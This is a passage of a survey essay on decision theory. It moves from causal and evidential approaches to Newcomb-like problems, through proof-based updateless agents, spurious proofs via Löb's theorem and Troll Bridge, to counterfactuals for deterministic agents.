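Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, show that the pattern is general. In their example, an agent will play a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Under CDT, the agent should turn itself into a cooperator before it is copied, because it will then get 2 instead of 1. After the copying, each agent treats the other's behaviour as beyond its influence, so under CDT both should remain defectors.

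They then ask what sort of agent a CDT agent would make itself into if it could change itself at some time t. It would become an agent that always takes whichever act would have been best according to the causal counterfactuals as they stood at t. Such an agent does well in every Newcomb-like problem that begins after t but still does badly in those that began earlier.

Soares and Fallenstein argue that this weakness could be expensive, because anyone with a copy of the agent's original code can place the agent in a problem that began in its past. They describe a researcher who has the original code of a wealthy AI system. He can release a virus that will cost him and the system $150 million each unless the system pays him $100 million. He will release it only if he is confident that the system will pay. After he gets the code, but before he decides, the system can rewrite itself to refuse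 payment. The researcher knows this and uses the original code to predict whether the system will do so.

A system whose code leads it to make itself unable to pay never faces the virus. But a system using CDT assumes that this change cannot affect the researcher's reading of its old code. If it is certain that the virus is coming, it concludes that being unable to pay would raise its loss from $100 million to $150 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it would spend $49 million to avoid the change that would have protected it.

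CDT therefore gives different advice at different times to an agent whose goals haven't changed. Yudkowsky and Soares think this disqualifies it as an account of rational choice, because agents who follow it would stop using it as soon as they could. They report that Simon Burgess and James Joyce accept the inconsistency and regard it as rational. The advice isn't contradictory, because what the agent can influence changes at noon. But a CDT agent has to make its commitments before then, whereas functional decision theorists claim that their agents don't need to bind themselves.

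### Binding oneself against a predictor and against a lesion

Burgess (2004), in *The Newcomb Problem*, divides the problem at the moment the predictor gets the information used for the forecast. Before that moment, an agent can still influence whether the million goes into the box, so she should commit to one-boxing. Afterwards, Burgess argues, the evidence supports two-boxing without qualification.

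Commitment also separates Newcomb's problem from the smoking lesion, a case philosophers often compare with it. In an imaginary world where smoking does not cause cancer, an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer, which only 1% of other people get. An agent values smoking at $1,000 and escaping the cancer at $1,000,000. As in Newcomb's problem, something her act doesn't affect determines whether she gets the million, and she then decides whether to take a further thousand. CDT implies that she should smoke, while EDT in its simplest form implies that she shouldn't, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion.

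Yudkowsky and Soares credit Burgess with the observation that a causal decision theorist would respond very differently to offers of binding in the two cases. One offer commits her to one-boxing and takes effect before the forecast. The other commits her not to smoke and takes effect before any cancer spreads. With a 99% accurate predictor and a probability c of cancer, her expected payoffs are:

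| | If she binds herself | If she does not |
|---|---|---|
| To one-box, before the forecast | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Not to smoke, before the cancer spreads | (1 − c) × $1,000,000 | (1 − c) × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |

The agent accepts the commitment to one-box but rejects the commitment not to smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that the two problems differ in a way that matters to choice. They say the difference is that a predictor models the agent's decision and a lesion does not.

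A causal decision theorist can agree about the two offers and explain them by timing alone. The commitment to one-box is worth having only if it comes before the forecast. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, consider a predictor who bases the forecast on the agent's genes at birth. Nothing the agent commits to later can affect that forecast, so CDT advises her to remain a two-boxer, much as it advises her to keep smoking. CDT would advise her differently only if she reasoned from a standpoint before her birth and imagined that she could alter her genes. Burgess's contrast is good evidence that a forecast can respond to earlier changes in the agent, but it gives no independent reason to let the forecast vary with a later choice.

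### Acting as one would have bound oneself

Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne suggested in 2004 that if binding is so useful, perhaps we shouldn't blame a decision theory for what happens to agents who can't bind themselves. Meacham (2010) examines this idea in *Binding and Its Consequences*. He treats the ability to bind oneself as having extra options, each of which leads straight to the outcome that the agent would have reached by following a particular plan to the end.

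Meacham finds that excusing agents who can't bind themselves would help EDT more than CDT in the "why ain'cha rich?" dispute. Arntzenius had devised a case in which EDT agents end up poorer than CDT agents. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten baseball games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she will win it. A CDT agent ignores this and bets on the Yankees every time, for an expected total gain of $7. An EDT agent bets on the Red Sox every time, because a winning bet on them pays more and a losing one costs less, and her expected total loss is $7.

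An evidential decision theorist who could bind herself would commit to betting on the Yankees before hearing any predictions, and would do as well as a causal decision theorist. But a causal decision theorist who can bind herself still ends up with $1,000 in Newcomb's problem if the predictor made the forecast before she was born.

Meacham rejects the excuse that agents would be fine if they could bind themselves. Being fine in some other situation doesn't make the theory's advice any better in the one they face. A different rule can also avoid the bad outcome without any binding. He calls this rule cohesive decision theory, and it tells an agent to act as she would have bound herself to act.

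The rule evaluates comprehensive strategies, each of which assigns an act to every decision problem the agent might meet. The value of a strategy S is

Σ ic(w : S) × iu(w),

where w ranges over the ways the world might be, iu(w) is how much the agent initially valued w, and ic(w : S) is her initial degree of belief in w on the supposition that she follows S. The supposition can be evidential or causal, so the rule comes in two versions. By "initial" Meacham prefers to mean the beliefs that she ought to have with no evidence at all. What she has learned since then still matters, because a strategy can prescribe different acts for different evidence.

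In Parfit's desert, a strategy of paying on arrival scores better than a strategy of keeping the money, provided the driver's forecast varies with the strategy. The traveller should therefore pay, even though he is already safe. The causal version of the rule gives this result only if following a strategy would affect the forecast. It is hard to see how following a strategy could affect a forecast made before the agent existed.

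Meacham admits that the rule has strange consequences of its own. Its evidential version requires an agent to take one box even when she can see that both are full. It also requires an alcoholic to go to a bar whose atmosphere she enjoys, although she expects to start drinking there. This is because the best strategy is to go and not drink, and the rule rates strategies as if she were sure to follow them.

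### When a useful disposition demands a harmful act

Parfit (2001) raised a related objection to Gauthier. In his example, a man has made himself into someone who ignores threats, and this disposition once saved his life. Now someone threatens to blow him up unless he hands over a coconut. If it is rational to act on any disposition that has benefited him more than it will harm him, he should refuse and die. Parfit finds this absurd, because having once had good reason to become someone who ignores threats gives the man no reason to stay that way when it will kill him.

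Gauthier answers that an agent should adhere to such a disposition and be true to his commitment. Parfit grants that this has some appeal for promises, since someone who has gained from being trustworthy may think it rational to keep his word even when that becomes a burden. But Parfit denies that it makes sense to talk of commitment when the disposition is to ignore threats.

Burgess (2012) reaches a similar verdict in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence* by comparing Newcomb's problem with Gregory Kavka's 1983 toxin puzzle. In the puzzle, a billionaire will pay someone a million dollars for intending, at midnight, to drink an unpleasant but harmless toxin the next afternoon. The payment depends only on the intention, so by the afternoon the person has nothing to gain from drinking. Burgess concludes that one can have a reason to intend an act without having a reason to perform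 it.

A defender of dispositions can reply that agents don't benefit from a disposition they would abandon at the crucial moment. In the timetable above, a machine that planned to run OneBox at noon and return to TwoBox at one would find the box empty if the predictor could read the plan. This reply works if the forecast accounts for whether the agent would change back. It helps little in the case of the man with the coconut. Someone who threatens a person who reliably ignores threats has evidently not foreseen that response, so ignoring the threat doesn't protect the person.

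Critics of Meacham's rule have asked why an agent should do what seems reasonable by her initial beliefs when she now knows more. Meacham answers that the objection begs the question if "reasonable" means whatever standard decision theory recommends. He thinks the theories have to be compared by how well their advice matches our judgements about cases. Fisher, in *Disposition-Based Decision Theory*, doubts that we can use such judgements to decide between a theory of dispositions and CDT. He favours the theory of dispositions because he thinks it better serves the purposes for which people use the notion of rationality.

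### An agent that might be the simulation

Some philosophers and computer scientists have tried to derive one-boxing from CDT without binding the agent, by changing what the agent believes about its own situation. Suppose the predictor makes her forecast by simulating the agent. The simulated agent is given the same description of the boxes and reasons the same way, so an agent facing the boxes can't rule out that it is the simulation.

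Cooper and colleagues work out what follows if the agent gives each possibility a probability of one half. If it is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to fill the real box, which is worth $1,000,000. If it is the real agent, taking one box costs $1,000. The expected advantage of one-boxing is therefore

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

Any probability above 1 in 1,001 of being the simulation would be enough, provided the simulated agent cares how much money the real one gets.

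This argument follows CDT's rule about what to hold fixed. A simulated choice causes the forecast, so the forecast can vary with it, whereas a real choice comes after the forecast and leaves it unchanged. The machine doesn't know whether it is making the simulated choice at noon or the real one at two o'clock. The argument has a problem if the machine can tell the two apart. Cooper and colleagues give the example of twins in a prisoner's dilemma who wear shoes of different colours. If each twin considers only the possibility of being someone who sees what she sees, CDT can again miss the best policy. Cooper and colleagues therefore allow an agent to treat itself as possibly being anything whose behaviour depends on its own, even if nobody is running a simulation.

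Imperfect predictors raise the further question of how likely the agent is to be a simulation. A predictor who is right 75% of the time might toss a coin, fill the box at random on heads, and simulate the agent on tails. A real agent exists either way, but a simulated one exists only on tails. On one view ("halfing"), the agent should still think heads and tails equally likely, which gives a probability of 1/4 of being the simulation. On another ("thirding"), it should divide its belief equally among its three possible positions, which gives 1/3. One-boxing has the higher expected payoff on both views, by $249,250 and about $332,667 respectively.

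Cooper and colleagues examine how widely a generalised form of thirding applies. Their standard is the best policy chosen in advance, where a policy may include randomising and the forecast varies with the policy. They prove that, as long as the forecast varies smoothly with the agent's probabilities, this policy is always among those that CDT can endorse, given suitable beliefs about where the agent might be. CDT endorses a policy here if no act looks better to an agent who expects to follow that policy. This holds exactly when no small shift of the policy towards any act would raise the payoff expected in advance.

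The best policy meets that condition, but so may others. In one example Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma with her twin Theodora, who wakes and chooses twice without remembering the first time, and who counts as cooperating only if she does so on both occasions. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects and 0 if only she cooperates. Each time Theodora chooses, she behaves as if she had run three simulations of Dorothea and followed the majority with probability 5/6. There are then six simulated Dorotheas for each real one, so Dorothea gives a probability of 6/7 to being simulated. CDT endorses three policies:

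| Dorothea's probability of cooperating | Her expected payoff in advance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| about 0.36 | 1.68 |
| about 0.88 | 2.19 |

Her best policy is to cooperate with probability 0.88, and her worst is to cooperate with probability 0.36. The beliefs that make CDT compatible with the best policy give her no reason to avoid the worst one.

The method also fails for some forecasts that jump instead of varying smoothly, as when a predictor fills the box only for agents certain to one-box. Cooper and colleagues prove that in one problem with such a jump, no reasonable beliefs about the agent's location make the best advance policy acceptable to CDT. Beliefs count as reasonable if they give some probability to being each exact copy that might exist, and none to being in a situation that has no chance of arising.

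Even where the method works, it recovers the policy that EDT would choose in advance. To one-box against the predictor who reads genes at birth, a CDT agent would have to take seriously the possibility that it is part of the predictor's reading of its genes. This is much harder to believe than that it is a running simulation.

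## Programs that reason about their own fixed output, 2009 to 2015

A CDT agent that believes it is a simulation can influence the forecast only if it might be what produces the forecast. In 2009 and 2010, LessWrong contributors tried a more direct method, in which an agent treats the forecast as a mathematical fact and works out how that fact depends on its own program's output.

Wei Dai began this work with *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI. The algorithm has its own source code S and a string X that holds all its memories and sensory data, and it has to choose an output string Y. Dai's proposal became known as updateless decision theory (UDT) because the agent picks the best policy without first updating its beliefs on what it has observed. Dai left one part unspecified, a "mathematical intuition module" that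 estimates what would follow from each possible output. Vladimir Slepnev and Vladimir Nesov replaced this module with a search for formal proofs and simplified the setting by removing the input X.

### A world with no marked variable

Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of "could" could look like*, models Newcomb's problem with two programs. The program agent() returns 1 for taking one box and 2 for taking both. The program world() calls agent() and returns the payoff in dollars. In outline:

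    world():
        if agent() = 1, put 1,000,000 in the opaque box; otherwise put in 0
        if agent() = 1, return the contents of the opaque box
        otherwise, return the contents of the opaque box plus 1,000

The first line represents the forecast and the other two represent the choice. Both programs are deterministic, and the agent can read their code.

Neither agent() nor world() takes an input, so the code of each fixes its output. Nesov (2010) calls them constant programs in *Controlling Constant Programs*. The calls to agent() in world() are not a variable that the agent sets, because replacing each call with the agent's code would make world() one long calculation, like 6288 + 1048, with nothing to vary.

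Nesov argues that one part of a calculation can control the result because an agent may be unable to work out an output that the code already determines. The agent normally doesn't know what it will return until it has finished deciding, but it can make the statement "agent() = 1" true by returning 1. If it has already proved what follows from that statement, it makes those consequences true as well.

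### Choosing by proof

Slepnev's agent works in three steps:

1. It searches for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form "if agent() = A, then world() = U".
2. When the search ends, it picks the proved statement with the largest U.
3. It returns the A in that statement.

The proofs can use Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, which can express what programs compute. In Newcomb's problem the proofs are short. If agent() = 1, the first line of world() puts a million in the opaque box and the second line returns it, so world() = 1,000,000. If agent() = 2, the first line leaves the box empty and the third line returns 1,000. Neither proof requires knowing what is inside agent(). The agent compares the two figures and returns 1.

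The word "if" in these statements has a weaker meaning than in everyday speech. In formal logic, "if p, then q" is true whenever p is false. Since the agent returns 1, the statement "if agent() = 2, then world() = 1,000" is true, and so is "if agent() = 2, then world() = 5,000,000". An agent that proved the second statement would take both boxes and receive less than 5,000,000.

Slepnev explains why this can't happen. If the agent proved the statement about five million, it would return 2, because no other statement has a U that large. But world() returns 1,000 when agent() = 2, so the agent would have proved something false. No such proof exists as long as arithmetic proves only truths.

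A proof that undervalues one-boxing would cause trouble too, but the same reasoning excludes it. Suppose the agent proved that if agent() = 1, then world() = 0. It can also prove that if agent() = 1, then world() = 1,000,000. Together these imply that agent() is not 1, and from there the agent could prove that one-boxing brings any sum at all, including five million. It would then return 1 and contradict what it had proved. (This assumes that the search has room left for the extra steps.)

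This answers the output question using only ordinary arithmetic. The agent compares what would follow from each output, although only one output is consistent with its code, and it never discovers the inconsistency in the others. Nesov suggests that a possible world here is just what follows from one of these outputs. The problem does not have to list the possible worlds, because the agent derives them from the definition of the actual one. Slepnev added that the method explains only an agent's what-ifs about itself. An agent that reasoned about a different agent in this way would fail badly.

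Soares and Fallenstein later gave a version called proof-based UDT, which checks the possible outcomes from best to worst and returns the first policy it can prove leads to the outcome it is checking. They apply it to their story of the researcher with the virus, assuming that the AI system has no chance to rewrite itself. The outcomes, in millions of dollars, are 0 if the virus is not released, −100 if it is released and the system pays, and −150 if it is released and the system refuses. The system first looks for a policy that provably leads to 0 and finds that refusing does, so it refuses. The researcher's prediction depends on the output of the same program, so the researcher foresees the refusal and does not release the virus, but would release it if the policy were to pay. A system that used CDT would pay.

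### A predictor with a differently written copy

An easier method for Slepnev's world() is to replace every call to agent() with the constant 1 and run the program, do the same with the constant 2, and pick the constant that gives the higher payoff. When a commenter asked what the search for proofs added to this, Slepnev admitted that it added little in such cases, but pointed out that world() might call another program that provably returns the same value as agent().

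Nesov's example has exactly this structure:

    world2():
        if agent2() = 1, put 1,000,000 in the opaque box; otherwise put in 0
        if agent() = 1, return the contents of the opaque box
        otherwise, return the contents of the opaque box plus 1,000

Here agent2() is the program that the predictor uses to forecast the choice. It computes the same output as agent() but need not resemble it in any other way, like the two makes of calculator. If we replace the visible call to agent() with a constant, agent2() keeps its old code and therefore its old output:

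| | agent2() returns 1 | agent2() returns 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Replace agent() with 1 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Replace agent() with 2 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

This is the first of Nozick's two tables again, so an agent using this method would return 2. Since agent2() computes the same output, it would also return 2, and the agent would get $1,000.

An agent that can prove agent() = agent2() takes one box instead. If agent() = 1, then agent2() = 1, so the box is full and world2() returns 1,000,000. If agent() = 2, then agent2() = 2, so the box is empty and world2() returns 1,000.

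Replacing the call intervenes on the act and holds the forecast fixed, because the predictor's code lies outside the part that changes. With the proof, the agent instead supposes something about an output and accepts whatever follows, including a different forecast. Nesov warns that the way a problem is written can hide this. If world2() were written as a program with an input slot for the agent's action, the problem would be the same, but a reader might think the action affects the payoff only through that slot. He recommends filling in every slot and letting the agent work out the dependencies from scratch. Even the call to agent() could be replaced with a differently written copy of the agent, in which case the agent's own code would appear nowhere in the world program.

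*Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs*, a 2012 LessWrong post, uses this framework to describe CDT. (ADT is ambient decision theory, Nesov's name for his version of UDT.) The causal agent in the post can run other programs but cannot prove that two programs have the same output. It can't find out what its copy will do by running it, because the copy would have to run another copy, and so on without end. It therefore treats the forecast as an unknown with some fixed probability and takes both boxes. But if the world program calls the same agent() twice, the agent takes one box, because its output enters the calculation in both places.

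A proof-based agent treats the forecast as depending on its act only when it can prove a link between the two. If the predictor bases its forecast only on a category, as in Neal's case of the philosophy students, there is no link to prove, and the agent takes both boxes. If the predictor is right for reasons that the agent can't put into a proof, the method gives no answer. Soares and Fallenstein point out that the method also works poorly when chance is involved, because no act then has a single provable outcome.

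A different problem arises when the agent has far more computing power than the predictor. The agent could run the predictor's program to the end, learn the forecast and then treat it as a known constant. The 2012 post suggests that the agent start with small limits on both simulation and proof and raise them gradually. It might then prove that its output equals the predictor's before it can compute the predictor's output.

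Soares and Fallenstein describe a game in which computing power puts an agent at a disadvantage. A human and a proof-based agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote, and otherwise neither receives anything. The human can't simulate the agent but has heard that it is a very good predictor, so he writes 9. The agent simulates him, finds that he writes 9, and writes 1 because any higher number would leave both with nothing.

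### Proving that $10 is worth nothing

The search for proofs can also go wrong when there is no predictor. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with the five-and-ten problem, which researchers had discussed since the early 2010s. An agent that cares only about money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. The world program returns 10 if the agent takes the $10 and 5 if it takes the $5.

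If the agent can prove that it will take the $5, it can prove anything about what would follow from taking the $10, since the supposition that it takes the $10 is false. It could prove that taking the $10 brings a million dollars, or that it brings nothing. Its choice then depends on which of these proofs it acts on.

Demski and Garrabrant's agent looks for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. If the agent searches for long enough, it always takes the $5, even though no sensible comparison favours the $5.

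To see why, let P be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0". The argument has five steps:

1. Suppose that P has a proof. The agent will find it and, following its code, take the $5.
2. The world program then returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent does not take the $10, so the second half of P is true as well, because its "if" clause is false.
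4. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent can carry out this reasoning about its own code, which means that arithmetic proves "if P is provable, then P".
5. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic therefore proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Löb's theorem, published in 1955, is what turns a mere possibility into a certainty. Write □P for "P is provable". The theorem is

□(□P → P) → □P.

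By Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove "if P is provable, then P" can also prove P. The system can therefore prove this conditional only for statements that it proves anyway, although one might expect a trustworthy system to accept it for every statement.

The agent's proof is correct. The agent does take the $5 and get $5, and P is true. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof spurious because the agent rejects the $10 after proving that taking it has a low value, and it can prove this only because it rejects the $10. Thinking for longer doesn't help, and neither does experience, because the agent never takes the $10.

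The result depends on how the programmer wrote the agent. Here the agent takes the $5 if it finds a proof and the $10 by default. If we swap the two bills in its code, the same kind of argument leads it to take the $10. *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, a post on LessWrong, challenges the first step, which moves from P's having a proof to this particular search's finding it. That step does require a further condition, which Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, states for an agent that accepts the first value it can prove for each act. To complete the argument, such an agent must know that if "taking the $10 brings $0" has a proof, its search will reach that proof before a proof of any other value. Limiting the agent's computing power isn't a dependable defence, because a version of Löb's theorem also holds for reasoners with limited resources, as Critch (2016) proved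 in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*.

Spurious proofs can also come from outside the agent. Slepnev (2012) gives a case in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* and credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem. The agent receives proofs from a separate program and checks them before acting. Act 1 brings 5 and any other act brings 10. The separate program searches for a proof that act 1 brings 5 and that every other act brings at most 5. Löb's theorem implies that such a proof exists. The agent checks it, finds no error, and chooses act 1, so it gets 5 instead of 10.

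The program that supplies the proofs can mislead the agent without being designed to. Suppose the world program carries out a long calculation before it returns the 10. A genuine proof that the other acts bring 10 has to include every step of that calculation, but a spurious proof can skip it. A search that tries short proofs first might therefore find the spurious one. If the long calculation ended in 0 instead, the same spurious proof would lead the agent to the right act for the wrong reason.

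### Doing what one has proved one will not do

Slepnev's 2010 agent avoids the five-and-ten trap by continuing to search after it finds a low value for an act, then acting on the highest value found. But the length at which it stops searching is arbitrary, and nobody can derive it from the world program. Without a limit, the agent would need another reason to stop, and it might stop at a spurious proof.

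Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, presents a solution that he developed with Nesov. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that correctly answers whether any given program will ever stop running. No real computer could do this, but the device removes the need for a limit. To learn whether a statement has a proof, the agent asks whether a program that searches for one would ever stop. The agent then follows three rules:

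1. If there is a proof that it will not perform some act, it performs that act at once.
2. Otherwise, for each act, it finds a payoff that provably follows from performing it. If it can't find one for every act, it gives up.
3. It performs the act with the highest payoff.

The first rule is called "playing chicken with the universe". In the five-and-ten problem, a proof that the agent will take the $5 would also yield a proof that it won't take the $10. The rule would then make the agent take the $10, so a false statement would be provable in arithmetic. If only true statements are provable in arithmetic, then there is no proof that the agent will take the $5, and the spurious argument can't begin.

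In Newcomb's problem, the first rule ensures that each act has only one provable payoff. Suppose arithmetic proved that one-boxing brings $42. Since it also proves that one-boxing brings $1,000,000, it would then prove that the agent doesn't take one box. But by the first rule the agent would take one box, so arithmetic would have proved a falsehood. Arithmetic therefore proves only the correct payoffs, and the agent takes one box.

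Anyone who assumes that arithmetic proves only truths can follow this reasoning and predict exactly what the agent will do. The agent can't make this prediction itself, because it reasons within arithmetic, which cannot prove its own soundness. The agent's output is still fixed, but proving what it will be requires a slightly stronger formal system than the one the agent uses.

Benson-Tilsen shows that something like the first rule is unavoidable for a simple class of agents. For each act, these agents go through a list of possible payoffs and record the first one they can prove. They then choose the act with the highest recorded payoff. If such an agent could prove that it will not perform an act, it could prove every payoff for that act, and it would record whichever came first on the list. If the list for the $10 bill starts with 0 and the list for the $5 bill starts with 5, the agent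 takes the $5. If both lists start with the highest possible payoff, a proof that the agent won't take the $10 would make the $10 look at least as good as anything else. Benson-Tilsen proves that, when the agent knows only which acts and payoffs are possible, only putting the best payoff first for every act guarantees the best result. Proof-based UDT does this by checking outcomes from best to worst.

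He nevertheless finds the rule unattractive, because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. It is unclear whether an agent that could edit its code would keep the rule. The rule also fits poorly with probabilities. An agent that reasons with probabilities would ask what to expect given that its program follows a certain policy. If it can deduce that the program won't follow that policy, this condition has probability zero, and the agent faces the same division by zero as TwoBox does under EDT. To avoid this, an agent might immediately perform any act it gives probability zero, but in one framework that Benson-Tilsen considers, this may only make the act's probability infinitely small.

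### Troll Bridge

A rule that prevents one kind of spurious proof can make another possible. Sam Eisenstat discovered the problem, and Demski (2019), in *Troll Bridge*, explains it with a story. An agent wants to cross a bridge. A troll will blow it up if the agent crosses for a "dumb reason", such as faulty logic. The first version has these payoffs:

| | Arithmetic is consistent | Arithmetic is inconsistent |
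|---|---|---|
| Agent crosses | 10 | −10 |
| Agent stays | 0 | 0 |

The agent performs the act with the highest provable payoff, so it is of the kind that handles the five-and-ten problem correctly. Mathematicians are confident that arithmetic is consistent, and if so, crossing is worth 10. But the agent can prove that crossing is worth −10:

1. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing brings −10, and suppose that it crosses anyway.
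2. Given its code, it would cross only if it had also proved that crossing brings something better.
3. Arithmetic would then prove two different payoffs for crossing. It could also confirm, by following the agent's code, that the agent crosses. So it would be inconsistent.
4. In that case the troll blows up the bridge, and crossing does bring −10.
5. So if it is provable that crossing brings −10, then crossing brings −10. By Löb's theorem, it is provable that crossing brings −10.

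The agent doesn't cross the bridge. Demski objects to its reasoning. The agent is certain that crossing would cause an explosion, when it should be unsure what would happen, and it reasons as if it could make arithmetic inconsistent by crossing. He doesn't object to the decision itself, since an agent that needs proof before it acts can't prove that its own logic is consistent.

The decision becomes hard to defend when the agent reasons with probabilities. This agent follows a version of the chicken rule: it crosses if it assigns crossing zero probability, and stays if it assigns staying zero probability. Otherwise it takes the act with the higher expected payoff, and stays in a tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

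Suppose again that crossing provably brings −10, and that the agent crosses. The agent would have expected −10 from crossing and 0 from staying, so only the chicken rule could have made it cross, and the troll blows up the bridge. Löb's theorem then gives the same conclusion as before. The size of the loss makes no difference. If the agent lost only 0.000001 in an explosion, it should cross for the chance to gain 10 if it thought an explosion unlikely, but it still refuses.

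Demski compares Troll Bridge to the smoking lesion. In both, a hidden fault would lead the agent to perform an act and would also bring about a bad result, so the act is evidence of the fault. He thinks the proof-based agent refuses to cross for the same reason that simple EDT advises against smoking: both methods add the act to what the agent knows and infer what follows. Proof-based agents let a forecast vary with the choice when the two are logically linked, and in Troll Bridge they let the consistency of arithmetic vary with the choice for the same reason.

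One commenter thought the agent's reasoning was sane. If the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do, so it should not cross. *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* has a shorter version of the problem in which this reasoning is easy to follow. A safe act brings 5, and a risky act brings 10 if arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it is not. The agent takes the risk only if it can prove that doing so brings 10, which requires proving that arithmetic is consistent. By a theorem of Kurt Gödel, arithmetic can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. So arithmetic proves that taking the risk brings 0.

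Demski answers the commenter with an analogy to chess. A player considering a move should work out where it leads without first assuming that only a lunatic would play it. Otherwise her reasoning might be circular, with her avoiding the move only because it looks insane, and the move looking insane only because she avoids it. This is a persuasive account of what the agent should ask. The troll's rule and the consistency of arithmetic determine whether the bridge is safe, and the agent changes neither by stepping onto it.

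Several obvious repairs fail. Letting the agent cross at random now and then, so that it can learn from experience that the bridge is safe, doesn't help if the troll punishes random crossing. Crossing at random is also a dumb reason, so the argument applies again. Demski reports that one kind of learning agent may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, until it finds the proof and stops crossing. Another proposed repair distinguishes genuine what-ifs from spurious ones by the length of their proofs. Slepnev had already objected that someone could alter a formal system to make some proofs longer than others, and according to Demski, Eisenstat's example was originally aimed at this idea.

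Demski calls this a catch-22, because agents with the chicken rule fail at Troll Bridge, while agents without it are open to the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem, which he considers much more common. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), he notes that an agent can easily pass Troll Bridge if it uses a separate notion of what would happen, based on physical or logical causes, instead of adding the act to what it knows. But that solution requires an account of counterpossibles, which the search for proofs was supposed to make unnecessary.

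### Programs whose output is already known

Searching for proofs works for an agent that can't prove what it will do, but not for a program as simple as TwoBox. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) shows this with a program that always returns "Low". The world program assigns payoffs of 3, 2 and 1 to the possible outputs High, Med and Low. Suppose proof-based UDT is used to find the best output for this program. It is easy to prove in arithmetic that the program doesn't return Med, and therefore that if it returned Med, the payoff would be 3. If the procedure checks Med before High, it recommends Med.

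The same thing happens with TwoBox in Newcomb's problem. Since arithmetic proves that TwoBox takes both boxes, it also proves that if TwoBox took one box it would get $1,000,000, and that if it took one box it would get nothing. Both statements are true as material conditionals, but neither helps us compare the options. The chicken rule can't help because it works only when it is in the code of the program being examined, and TwoBox doesn't have it.

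Proof-based UDT avoids this difficulty when it examines itself, because a proof that it won't choose some policy would lead to a contradiction. Soares and Fallenstein don't consider this a full solution. They ask in what sense a program that can only return "Low" could have chosen High, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it counts as an agent. Later work moved away from formal proofs. Functional decision theory uses graphs instead, and *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies versions of UDT that maximise expected payoffs, partly because Löb's theorem had obstructed earlier work on agents that must prove their actions meet some standard.

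Benson-Tilsen mentions a way to avoid spurious proofs. If the payoff depends only on which act a program performs, one can run the world program with other programs in the agent's place and see what payoff each one gets. This gives correct values because the other programs do return other outputs. He sets the method aside because he wants to understand agents that can recognise copies of themselves by logical deduction. The method also answers the question of what would happen if the agent's program were replaced, so in Nesov's world2(), if the predictor still held a copy of the old program, its prediction would not change.

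## Deterministic agents and what must differ if the act differs, from 2013

The output of a program like TwoBox follows from its code by logic alone. If the laws of physics are deterministic, then those laws and the state of the world at any one time together determine everything that happens later, including how each person is made and what she does. Arif Ahmed used two bets, published in 2013 and 2014, to argue against CDT on this basis. Neither bet involves a predictor, but both require a causal decision theorist to say what else would have been different if a deterministic agent had acted differently.

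### What has to give way

Suppose a woman takes both boxes, the past and the laws of nature fixed her makeup, and her makeup fixed her act. If she had taken one box, the past or the laws would have been different, or the link between her makeup and her act would have broken. As Schwarz explains in *Decision-making under determinism* (2014), an agent has no causal control over the past or the laws, so it seems she should hold both fixed when she compares her options. But together they entail what she will do, so she can't hold both fixed and still vary the act.

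Most causal decision theorists follow Lewis in holding that if the agent had acted differently, some actual law of nature would have been broken. On his account, as McNamara (2024) describes it in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, the nearest world in which she takes one box has the same history as ours until shortly before the act. Then a small violation of our laws, which Lewis called a miracle, leads her to choose differently. For example, a neuron might fire that did not fire in our world. The predictor examined her before the miracle, so the forecast is the same.

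The philosopher Cian Dorr proposed in 2016 that the past would differ instead of the laws. Our laws then hold throughout the nearest world, and its large-scale history is much the same as ours, but its microscopic details differ all the way back. Whether the forecast also differs depends on what the predictor examined. A predictor who went by the woman's degree subject would make the same forecast despite a few displaced particles, but one who calculated her act from the position of every particle would forecast one-boxing.

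The remaining option changes only the act and keeps the past, the laws and the agent's makeup as they are. No possible world is like that, so Williamson and Sandgren, in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, suggest adding impossible worlds to Lewis's account. Functional decision theorists also reason about impossible cases, but they let the prediction change with the choice, while this proposal keeps it fixed.

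Gallow avoids the question with a causal model. In an example from *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, someone declines to bet on a coin, which then lands heads. To find whether he would have won, one changes the bet, keeps the coin's result, and applies the payout rule. The model has no equation for what led him to decline, so only the bet has to be changed.

| What gives way | Makeup when the predictor looks | Forecast |
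|---|---|---|
| The laws, shortly before the act | Same | Same |
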